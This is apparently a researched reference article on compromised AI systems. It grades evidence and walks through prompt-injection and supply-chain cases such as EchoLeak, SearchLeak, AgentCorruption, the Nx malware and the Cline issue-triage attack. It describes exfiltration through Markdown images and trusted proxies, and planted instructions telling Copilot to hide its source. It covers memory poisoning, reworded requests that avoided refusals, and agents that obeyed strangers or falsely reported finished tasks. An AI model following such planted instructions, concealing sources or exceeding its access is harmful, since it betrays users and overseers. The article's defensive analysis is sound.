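# Manipulated and compromised AI systems: what documented cases show

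## What counts as a compromised AI system, and how strong the evidence is

A compromised AI system is one that an outsider has manipulated or altered so that it works against the people who rely on it. Since chatbots gained access to email, files and the web, security researchers have shown many ways to do this, and AI companies have begun to report on attackers who use AI systems as tools. Some writers on AI risk conclude that manipulated and compromised systems are already a threat. Judging that claim requires knowing what has happened to real people and organisations, and who can confirm it.

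### How planted text turns a model

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by computing which tokens are likely to come next and adding one of them. A chatbot is a language model with some text placed before the conversation. That text includes the system prompt, which is the standing instructions an operator, such as a bank with an online help desk, gives the model before any user writes to it.

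An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or sending mail. The model acts through tools, which are ordinary software for tasks like searching the web or reading a calendar. It writes a request for a tool, the surrounding program runs the tool, and the result comes back to the model as more text. The model then uses the result to choose its next action. Many agents also take third-party add-ons that give them new abilities.

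The system prompt, the user's request, a web page and a stranger's email all reach the model as one long stream of tokens, which the model continues. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem to an older flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form on a website, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this entirely with a "parameterised" query, which ensures that the database never treats what a visitor typed as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can train it to give priority to the system prompt, or mark outside text as data, and these measures lower the odds of an attack working. But the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two, and David C thinks the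 flaw may never go away entirely.

In one example, a recruiter has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him, and the model does. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in content it reads. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user is usually the victim of an indirect prompt injection, and may never see the hidden instructions.

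*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of how attackers can compromise an AI system through text its user didn't write. It was already well known that users could override a chatbot's instructions with their own prompts. In the attacks the paper describes, the user is innocent, and an attacker plants instructions where the system is likely to find them. The instructions can sit on a website that the attacker pushes up the search rankings, arrive by email, or hide in a passage that the user copies and pastes. In the website case, the user asks an ordinary question, the system fetches the planted page along with legitimate ones, and the instructions become part of the model's input. The paper compares processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code. If the model has tools, it can use them to send data back to the attacker.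 If it has none, it can still manipulate the user through conversation.

The team tested the idea on mock applications and on two real products. The mock applications ran on OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and had search, email, address book and memory tools that returned prepared content and didn't affect real systems. In one test, the mock email assistant read a planted message and forwarded it to contacts in the address book, as a computer worm would. In another, the model saved planted instructions to its memory. After the researchers reset the model, it retrieved the instructions when the user asked about the last conversation.

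The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which was a live product. They wrote invisible instructions into a web page on their own machine, opened it beside the chatbot, and played the part of the user. The instructions told the chatbot to persuade the user without raising suspicion, but not how to do it. After a question about the weather, the chatbot asked about the user's plans and then his work. When it learned that he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his real name. It also followed planted instructions of a kind that made it end the chat when a user typed them in. The results were weaker for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Instructions in a package's comments could steer its suggestions, but the effect was much smaller inside larger projects. The researchers stood in for the victim in every test, so the results show that the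 attack works, but not whether anyone else was using it.

### Four kinds of case

The term "AI attacks" covers situations that have little in common. They fall into four kinds, based on who controls the system and how they came to control it. The examples here are invented.

A hijacked system serves an outsider because of content it read while working. Suppose a landlord lets an agent handle her inbox. A stranger sends a message requesting the tenants' bank details in white text on a white background, and the agent replies with them. This is data exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. It happened without anyone altering the software the landlord received from its maker.

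An AI system is altered when someone changes its training data, weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets), instructions or components without authority. For example, a contractor leaving a lender might add a line to the system prompt of its help desk chatbot, telling it to send anyone in debt to his cousin's loan firm. Every customer would then get the altered version. Alteration also includes data poisoning, which is planting material in a model's training data to change its behaviour, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. Some alterations arrive through a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software or a component that the victims already trust.

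Some cases have features of both hijacked and altered systems. The memory test by Greshake and colleagues, for example, starts as a hijack but has a lasting effect. The attacker's way in determines the category, so a system that picked up lasting instructions from a planted email still counts as hijacked.

A misused system works for an attacker who controls it, often after the attacker has lied to it about the purpose of the task. For example, a thief might open an account with an AI company, claim to be a consultant with permission to test a hospital's network, and set an agent to look for a way in. The agent does what its user asked, and the victim is the hospital, which may not use AI at all.

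An out-of-scope system causes harm by exceeding its task, with no attacker involved. For example, a company might tell an agent to cut its storage bill, and the agent might find a supplier's password in an old file, log in and delete the supplier's backups. Such cases belong in this discussion for two reasons, even though strictly speaking nobody compromised the agent. First, the supplier would find the event hard to tell from a break-in, since someone else's software used a password it had no right to and destroyed data. Second, comparing these cases with attacks helps to find the cause of the harm. If agents with no attacker behind them do as much damage as hijacked ones, much of the danger lies in the access that people give them, and keeping attackers out would solve only part of the problem. Counting only attacks by people would also leave out what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 to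 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The evidence grades

Each case carries an evidence grade from 1 to 5, for what it proves:

1. A laboratory result on a research model.
2. A demonstration on a shipped product.
3. An attempt seen in the wild, with no confirmed victim.
4. Harm that one party confirms.
5. Harm that parties independent of each other confirm.

"In the wild" means outside research and testing, against people or organisations that did not agree to it. A case involving a mock application gets grade 1 whichever model the application uses, so the 2023 email worm gets a 1 and the Bing Chat conversation a 2. Two newspapers that repeat one company's blog post count as one party. The grade does not measure how serious a case is. A security flaw that exposes a million inboxes stays at 2 until someone exploits it outside a test, while the confirmed theft of a single password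 gets at least a 4.

The scale is original to this reference. The closest existing one is in ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describe three levels of "technique maturity". A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research setting, demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack) or on a realistic system, and realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter the catalogue by level, according to Cunningham (2026), who manages research and development at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. ATLAS rates techniques, though, and its top level covers both a minor incident and a theft that several parties have verified. Grades 3, 4 and 5 of this reference's scale distinguish between such cases because the argument over whether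 there is a present threat depends on the difference.

### Three questions for every case

The organisations that report cases often have a stake in them. An AI company that reports catching attackers on its service shows that it is watching for misuse, but also advertises how capable its product is. A security firm has a remedy to sell, and a victim may prefer to say as little as possible. These interests don't make a report false, but they make independent confirmation valuable, and it is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to shape, with an advisory panel that includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It marks with an asterisk every reference that comes from a for-profit AI company or has mostly company authors. All four references it cites for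 its statement that groups linked to nation-states use AI to improve their hacking are marked this way.

We cannot tell from rising crime figures alone how much AI added to what criminals could already do with ordinary tools. Criminals were stealing data long before they had language models, and better detection can also push the figures up. Bengio and colleagues cite a 92.7% rise in the volume of data taken by ten major families of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). They nevertheless judge AI's contribution to the growth in data and credential theft to be limited and probably secondary to other factors, though they allow that some attackers would hardly have managed without it. For phishing and deepfakes, they think it very likely that AI contributed.

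A description of the harm should specify what was lost, such as money, files or working systems, and who lost it. A report that attackers "targeted" thirty companies does not show whether any of them were harmed.

### Existence, use and harm

People arguing about AI security often conflate three claims: that a weakness exists, that attackers use it, and that it causes much harm. Good evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

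The weakness is about as well established as anything in the field. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 leading models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Attackers can raise their odds by trying again. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 5% of the time at the lower rate and about 59% of the time at the higher one.

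Other tests found much higher success rates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites benchmarks with rates above 60%, and a study of commercial coding agents with rates of 50 to 80%. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the models, the attacks and the way successes were counted, and rankings of models are suspect for the same reason. In a test described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the security firm Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions with injected text, but it had trained its automated attacker against Claude models, so the results may not compare developers fairly. Bengio and colleagues find that the rates developers report for their own models have been falling but remain relatively high.

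However large these numbers are, they cannot raise a case above grade 2. The weakness is also harder to exploit against a stranger than in a test. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks in simulated workplaces, notes that the attacker plants the content but cannot control whether or when an agent reads it.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes the use of AI in attacks very differently from attacks on AI systems. It finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI in their operations, mostly to speed up or enlarge existing methods. It says that the use of AI to manipulate people is documented but not yet widespread. It identified no attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish without human help, but its evidence dates from before December 2025, so that finding needs checking against the events of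 2026.

A single box in the same chapter covers attacks on AI systems. It lists prompt injection, corruption of the databases that a system consults, and supply-chain attacks, but names no victims. According to the box, nobody has established whether tampering, or secret interference with a model during its development, is feasible in practice. Researchers have trained simple hidden objectives into models, but they disagree about whether ordinary security measures would stop an outsider from doing the same to a commercial model.

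The claim of much harm has the weakest support of the three. Bengio and colleagues call it uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, because cause and effect are hard to separate. David C wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection attacks were reported regularly, but he treated serious damage as a future risk. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases and few of their owners had dealt with the flaw. He warned that a similar wave of breaches "may follow" if developers now build language models into most applications with the same lack of care.

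## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak files

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. An outsider could email an employee of a company that used Copilot, and Copilot would later follow instructions in the email and send the outsider private data. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Greshake and colleagues had used a planted email to take over a mock assistant in their 2023 tests, and EchoLeak made the same kind of attack possible on a product that companies were using every day.

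Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, but further problems came to light in May. Aim held back its findings until the repair was complete, then published them on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, gave these later dates in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The flaw is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (Abdullahi, 2025, *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*). Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Nobody has named a victim, so EchoLeak is grade 2.

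### How the data got out

The most detailed account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, from Aim's own research team. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds what it finds to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so Copilot also searches text written by strangers.

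The attacker first has to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Microsoft hasn't published how Copilot's search works, so Ravia assumes a common design, in which software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fetches the passages closest in meaning to the question. Under that design, a short email would match only a narrow range of questions, so Aim wrote a long one that the software would split into pieces. Each piece had a heading on something employees often ask about, such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions. In Aim's demonstration, Copilot retrieved the email when asked about various topics.

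Suppose an employee asks how to apply for parental leave. Copilot finds the email along with the company's real leave policy and puts both into the model's input. The planted instructions direct the model to add the most sensitive information it can find there to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. The server logs the addresses that browsers request from it, so a request for this address delivers the data even if the page doesn't exist.

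This could expose anything in the model's current input, including the earlier conversation and any documents Copilot had fetched, but it didn't give the attacker unrestricted access to the company's files. It also depended on the employee using Copilot. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's account it reads the planted email only when a question leads it to retrieve that email. "Zero-click", Aim's term, means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything or interact with the email at all.

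### Why each defence failed

Microsoft had several defences against this kind of attack, and Aim got past all of them.

The first was a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions and stop them before they reach the model. Aim worded the email as if its instructions were for the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples, since an injection can be about any topic, in any tone or language. But more examples would help only to a limited extent, because ordinary office emails often tell people to do things, and the wording of Aim's email gave little sign that it was meant for a machine.

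Copilot also had a filter that removed links to outside websites from its answers. Copilot writes those answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A Markdown link usually has the address straight after the words that the reader clicks on, but the address can also appear elsewhere in the text, and Microsoft's filter didn't check for links written that way.

Somebody still has to click on a link, so Aim had Copilot include an image instead, which a browser loads automatically. The filter was supposed to catch external images too, but it had the same gap.

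The next obstacle was Microsoft's content security policy, a list of the places from which the browser may load things like images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many of Microsoft's own services were. Aim found a SharePoint service that would fetch any address it was given, though the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server passed the request on to the attacker with the data inside.

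Copilot usually cites its sources, which could have revealed the attack. The email contained an instruction, ostensibly for its recipient, never to refer to the email, with compliance given as the reason. Copilot did not cite the email.

The gaps in the link filter and the browser policy were ordinary bugs that web developers have been fixing for decades. The model also followed instructions in a stranger's email, which was a different kind of problem. Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company got the model to use data from inside it. Aim sells a defence against this, and Ravia thinks a precise name will help people build precise defences. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, disagrees with him. Willison sees nothing new in the pattern, because language models have never been able to take account of where text came from.

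Willison has the better of this argument, but the name matters less than the remedy.

 

In *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend combining several measures: separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, filtering inputs and outputs, tightening the browser policy, and basing access to data on where a request came from. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would need either models that can tell instructions from data or applications with mandatory guardrails around the model.

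### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. He argues that any system with all three will have the same security problem.

The rule lets people guess which products are exposed before anyone attacks them. An assistant that manages an inbox has all three, because it reads private mail, strangers can write to it, and it can send replies. A browser assistant logged in to its user's accounts also has all three, as does a sales agent that reads a public enquiry form and can look up customer records. A help desk chatbot that only sees published manuals has no private data to lose. A tool that summarises a company's own minutes and reads nothing from outside gives an attacker nowhere to plant instructions.

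Of the three, the route by which data leaves is the easiest to overlook. Displaying an image was enough to leak data, so Copilot didn't need a tool for sending messages to strangers.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that security staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, have since given companies much the same advice. They warn against letting one agent hold all three capabilities. But people want agents for this combination, and an email assistant, for example, isn't much use if it can't read mail from outsiders.

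AWS also recommends limiting what an agent can reach. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which each database checks what the user is allowed to see, whatever the agent requests. This stops a manipulated agent from fetching the finance department's records for someone in sales. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, because the employee was allowed to read the stolen data.

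The trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent with no way to send data out can still delete files or mislead its user. It also doesn't show how often attacks succeed, but the 2026 public competition gives a rough idea. Participants attacked agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and had to make the agent do something harmful while hiding this from the user, much as Aim kept its email out of Copilot's citations. Only a small share of attempts succeeded, but an attacker with his own Copilot account could test an email until it worked before sending it to a victim.

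In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) took a looser approach. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers made both innocent and hostile requests to live agents that had email accounts, files, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and sometimes reported that they had finished tasks when they hadn't. The study collects examples of failure and doesn't measure how common they are. The team set up the agents in its own laboratory, so the evidence is grade 1.

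### The same weakness in 2026

If EchoLeak had been a one-off mistake, repairing it would have settled the matter. Researchers found similar flaws in several products the following year.

The closest match was in Copilot itself. *SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack on Copilot's search page for businesses. A link to that page can contain a search query, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. If an employee clicked on an attacker's link, Copilot would search her mailbox and put the title of an email into the address of an image. Email titles often contain login codes, and Varonis says the same method could also reach calendar entries and company files.

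Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answers into harmless plain text, but it ran only after the answer was finished. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The browser's policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a feature that fetches a picture from any address, so it did what Teams had done in EchoLeak. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. Fixing the Teams route had not solved the general problem that a trusted server may fetch an address for anyone who asks.

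Unlike EchoLeak, SearchLeak required a click and delivered the planted text as the user's own query. The link led to a real Microsoft site and would have looked safe. Training a model to follow its user's instructions over those in outside documents wouldn't have helped, because the planted text came in as the user's instructions. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, as The Next Web reports, and has repaired it. Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it only 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Varonis names no victim, so this is another grade 2.

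The consumer version of Copilot was also vulnerable. United Nations University describes CoSnitch, another one-click leak that Varonis found (CVE-2026-24301, severity 8.8). The researchers kept asking Copilot why it had blocked a certain action, and learned from its explanations how to get around the block. This is also grade 2.

Another firm, Capsule Security, found flaws in two products that companies use to build their own agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker could type instructions into a public form, and an agent that processed the form would leak company data. This is the sales agent that the trifecta identifies as risky. Both companies issued fixes. The case also shows how a demonstration can come to be reported as an incident. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the case as realised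 harm and describes the flaws as exploited in practice. But the entry's text is AI-generated and identifies nobody who lost data, so the case stays at grade 2.

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a way for any other extension in the same browser to take over Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, without using hidden text. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, and it didn't check whether the click came from a person. Another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, this happened silently. This demonstration is also grade 2.

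### AgentCorruption

The most far-reaching of these demonstrations concerned Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which companies run their own agents. Zenity Labs, a security research group, published it on 8 October 2026 under the name AgentCorruption. The attacker simply chatted with an agent open to the public. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the steps.

Each agent on the platform runs in its own small virtual machine, where a metadata service gives programs temporary credentials for other parts of Amazon's cloud. Zenity built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests. When Zenity asked it to in the chat, the agent fetched its credentials and sent them to an outside server.

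By default, the credentials covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so whoever held them could download the other agents' source code, read private conversations, retrieve stored passwords for connected services and call internal agents that were never meant to be public. Narrower permissions would have confined the attacker to the agent he started with.

The researchers could also write to other agents' long-term memory. They planted entries that told an agent to check an outside web address before every answer and follow any instructions it found there. Stolen credentials expire within hours, but the planted entries stay in memory while the company's employees keep using an agent they trust. Greshake and colleagues had already shown this kind of lasting compromise in a mock application. Zenity showed it on a commercial platform, though with agents set up for the test.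 AgentCorruption is a hijack, at grade 2.

AWS was slow to fix the problems. Zenity reported the credential problem on 25 December 2025 and the broad default permissions on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service, which made the first step of the attack harder. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* attributes that step to the older version. The default permissions were unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September, more than eight months after Zenity reported them, AWS had cut them back.

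AWS doesn't accept that this was a vulnerability. It closed Zenity's first report as merely "informative", and a spokesperson described the findings as "expected and documented behavior". AWS has a point, since customers could have set narrower permissions themselves. But many people keep the defaults, which AWS did eventually change.

### What a flaw without a victim proves

EchoLeak is much stronger evidence than a test on a mock application because it shows that an outsider could have taken private data from a widely used product with its defences switched on. As far as Aim knows, no setting or care by employees would have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, which is fair if "real-world" refers to the product, but it would be wrong to read the phrase as a claim that there were victims.

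Aim said it knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft said there were none. These statements aren't independent confirmation, because Microsoft runs the service and holds most of the records that would show an attack. In the statement Goldman quotes, Microsoft didn't explain how it had checked. Victims would have had little to notice, because the attack required no clicks and Copilot didn't cite the email.

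Still, most likely nobody used EchoLeak to steal anything. Aim's researchers spent about three months studying Copilot to find it, and most thieves have easier methods. No victim of EchoLeak is known, but attackers have used injections elsewhere, including as one step in a software theft.

Microsoft's position is that the disclosure process worked. It thanked Aim for reporting the problem so that it could be fixed "before our customers were impacted". This is a reasonable reply to anyone who cites EchoLeak as proof of present harm, because researchers found the flaw first and kept it private, which gave Microsoft time to fix it for every customer at once. A long list of repaired flaws may partly reflect how many people are looking for them.

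The reply is less reassuring about the next flaw. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, which Gruss considered very slow, and customers were unknowingly exposed throughout. Disclosure also works only if the vendor agrees that there is something to fix, as the dispute over AgentCore shows. Each repair closed a particular route of attack, but the model could still take a stranger's words as instructions.

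## Coding assistants and add-ons turned against their users

Attacks on programmers' tools have had known victims, unlike Copilot's flaws. In August 2025, attackers added malware to a programming tool called Nx. The malware tried to use AI assistants on the victims' own computers to find passwords and keys. The attack exposed private code from hundreds of organisations, though the AI assistants contributed very little to it.

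Programmers are attractive targets because their computers hold credentials for other systems and run a lot of code written by strangers. Most projects rely on packages, ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry such as npm, the main one for JavaScript. A package can contain a script that runs as soon as someone installs it, so whoever controls a popular package can run commands on many computers. Many programmers now also have a coding assistant on the same machine, an agent that can read their files and run commands for them.

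### How attackers got into Nx

Nx helps programmers build and test large projects. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem, reports about 6 million installations a week, while the security firm StepSecurity reports 4 million.

The attackers got in through an ordinary programming mistake. Nx keeps its code on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes. On 21 August 2025, the team added an automatic check on the titles of these proposals. The check pasted each title into a command and ran it, so any command contained in the title would also run. SQL injection exploits the same kind of mistake, and neither attack requires AI.

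OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), a copy of Nx's security advisory in a public database of software flaws, gives the full timeline. Someone pointed out the problem on X the same evening, and the Nx team removed the check the next afternoon. But older branches (parallel versions of the code) still contained it, and Nx believes the attackers sent their proposal to one of those on 24 August. The check ran with permission to change the project. The attackers used that permission to run a modified version of the job that publishes Nx, which sent them the publishing key.

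On the evening of 26 August, US Eastern time, the attackers published eight malicious versions of the nx package in about two hours, along with versions of several related packages. A user reported the problem at 8:30 pm, but nobody on the team noticed until 9:58. npm took the nx package down at 10:44. Strumpflohner puts the exposure at four hours, though according to the advisory's timeline, two of the related packages remained available until the next morning.

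Some victims didn't use Nx in their projects but had Nx Console, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension downloaded the latest nx package to check its version number. This ran the malware, so people could have their keys stolen that evening by opening their editor.

### What the malware asked the assistants to do

Most of what the malware did was conventional. It copied the victim's GitHub and npm keys and environment variables (settings where programmers often store passwords). It then created a public repository (a project folder on GitHub) in the victim's account and uploaded everything there in an encoding that anyone could reverse. The cloud security firm Wiz worked with victims after the attack. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* suggests that the attackers chose this method to protect themselves, because they didn't need to set up their own server.

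Unusually, the malware also looked for three command-line AI assistants: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission prompts turned off and gave it a written request to search the computer for files that might be of interest. The assistant only had to list the files' locations, and the malware then uploaded the files.

These assistants were misused systems. A program running on their user's account sent them a request, and they had no obvious way to tell that it hadn't come from the user. Nobody had altered the assistants or hidden instructions in something they were reading.

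Wiz found at least three versions of the request, which the attackers rewrote during the evening. The earliest listed the file types to look for, especially cryptocurrency wallets. Another described the assistant as an authorised security tester, and Wiz saw that mentioning "penetration testing" led to refusals. The latest left out this claim and just asked for configuration files.

### How often the AI step worked

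Wiz and another security firm, GitGuardian (2025), both measured the results, using the data that the malware had published from victims' accounts.

Wiz found that about half the victims had at least one of the three assistants. Some of the assistants couldn't run, for example because the account had no credit left. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Gemini refused less often, but in almost a quarter of cases its default settings limited it to the current project's folder. Many other searches, with all three assistants, covered only Nx's own folder and found 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the AI step extracted data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets, such as passwords and keys, in more than 20,000 files uploaded this way. Most of the secrets were keys for AI services and cloud platforms, and Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency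 data.

GitGuardian found assistants on only 33% of the affected systems. The malware tried to use them on 366 systems, and 95 of those (26%) produced the list of files. This is close to Wiz's result, although GitGuardian counted lists written and Wiz counted data taken. GitGuardian thinks many of the assistants refused, and some explicitly declined to help collect credentials. Wiz's breakdown suggests that bad luck and bad setup contributed at least as much to the malware's failures as refusals did.

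The refusals did protect some people, but I would be wrong to call them a reliable defence.

A programmer might well ask an assistant to list configuration files, and the attackers could reword their request at any time. Models also vary widely in how often they refuse attacks. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*. The models that completed the tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. Kodathala proposes a gateway on a separate computer that checks each action against what the user is allowed to do. It stopped every attack in his own tests, but the assistants on the Nx victims' computers had built-in tools for files and commands, and he notes that an agent with such tools can bypass the gateway.

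### The damage, and the AI's share of it

According to Wiz, more than 1,700 users had their secrets published. GitGuardian recovered 2,349 distinct secrets from 1,079 repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. GitHub took the repositories down, but anyone could have copied them before then.

On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub keys to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700, from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. GitGuardian counted 10,767 and found another 82,901 secrets in them, of which 11,168 still worked. Neither firm explains the difference between the two repository counts. From 31 August, two compromised accounts published over 500 more repositories, all belonging to one organisation.

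Faster action could have prevented much of this. On the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had removed the first batch of leaked secrets, almost 90% of the stolen GitHub keys still worked. The figure fell to about 5% only when GitHub cancelled keys in bulk, some time before the evening of 30 August. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, most of which hadn't known they were affected.

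Nx confirms that attackers stole its key and published the malware, and two firms separately recovered the victims' data, so the attack is grade 5. The narrower claim that AI assistants helped steal working secrets is grade 4, because only Wiz has counted those secrets.

The outcome would have been nearly the same without the AI. The attackers got in through a faulty script. The malware took the GitHub keys directly, and the attackers used those keys to expose the private repositories. The AI searches yielded fewer than 100 working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000 before the private repositories were exposed. An ordinary program could have done the searching, probably more reliably, since the earliest request was mostly a list of file names to match. Wiz thinks AI offered the attackers flexibility and novelty, which might help malware escape detection, but also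 gave it more ways to fail.

Attackers reached Nx's users again in May 2026, and the method Nx describes did not require AI. A contributor's computer received a tampered package from another project, TanStack, during a routine installation. A week later, a malicious version of Nx Console was available for 39 minutes.

### The wiping instruction in Amazon Q

A month before the Nx attack, an outsider put a more destructive request into Amazon's coding assistant, the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the problem to an overly permissive GitHub key in the system that built the extension. The outsider used the key to add code to the project, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

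According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the person who claimed responsibility said he had submitted a proposed change on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". The release followed on 17 July.

According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the new code was meant to start Amazon's command-line assistant and ask it to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. Amazon Q is an altered system because the outsider changed the software itself before users received it.

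The code contained a syntax error. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the US government's entry for the flaw, the code ran when the user opened the extension, but its call to the assistant failed. AWS says the code did not change any customer's systems. This claim is easier to check than Microsoft's about EchoLeak, because the faulty code was on users' computers, where others could examine it.

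The extension had more than 964,000 installations in total, but AWS's bulletin doesn't say how many people received version 1.84.0. The case is grade 3 because there is no confirmed victim. 404 Media broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The hacker told the outlet that he wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". The Information criticised AWS for not warning the public until the evening of 23 July, six days after the release.

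The serious failure was that an outsider could change what Amazon shipped. Anyone who can add code to an extension can have that code delete files directly, so the outsider didn't need the AI assistant. A scanner may be less likely to flag a request in English than a deletion command, but there's no evidence that this is how the change got through.

### Cline's issue triage

The attack on Cline, by contrast, probably came through an AI system. Cline is an open-source coding assistant, available as an editor extension with more than 5 million installations and as a command-line program on npm. In December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that the public posts on Cline's GitHub page. *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and that Claude could run commands when it read one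 (Rizwan, 2026).

In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) showed how a GitHub issue's title could lead to a malicious release of Cline. An attacker could write a title instructing Claude to install a package before continuing, and the package would run the attacker's code. The job that sorted issues had no publishing keys, but it shared a cache (a store of saved files) with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. The attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with tampered ones. When the nightly job loaded those files, the attacker could steal its publishing keys. Khan tested the first step on a copy of the project, and Claude installed the package every time.

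Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without getting a real answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting job within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong npm key, leaving the exposed one working. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working keys. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had cancelled them all. On 17 February, someone used the exposed npm key to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

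The attacker had probably stolen the key before Khan's article came out. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened it on 28 January, with a title copied from tests Khan had left in a public project, and closed it about five minutes later. Khan had also noticed that several of Cline's nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February, in a way typical of a tool he had written to demonstrate this kind of attack.

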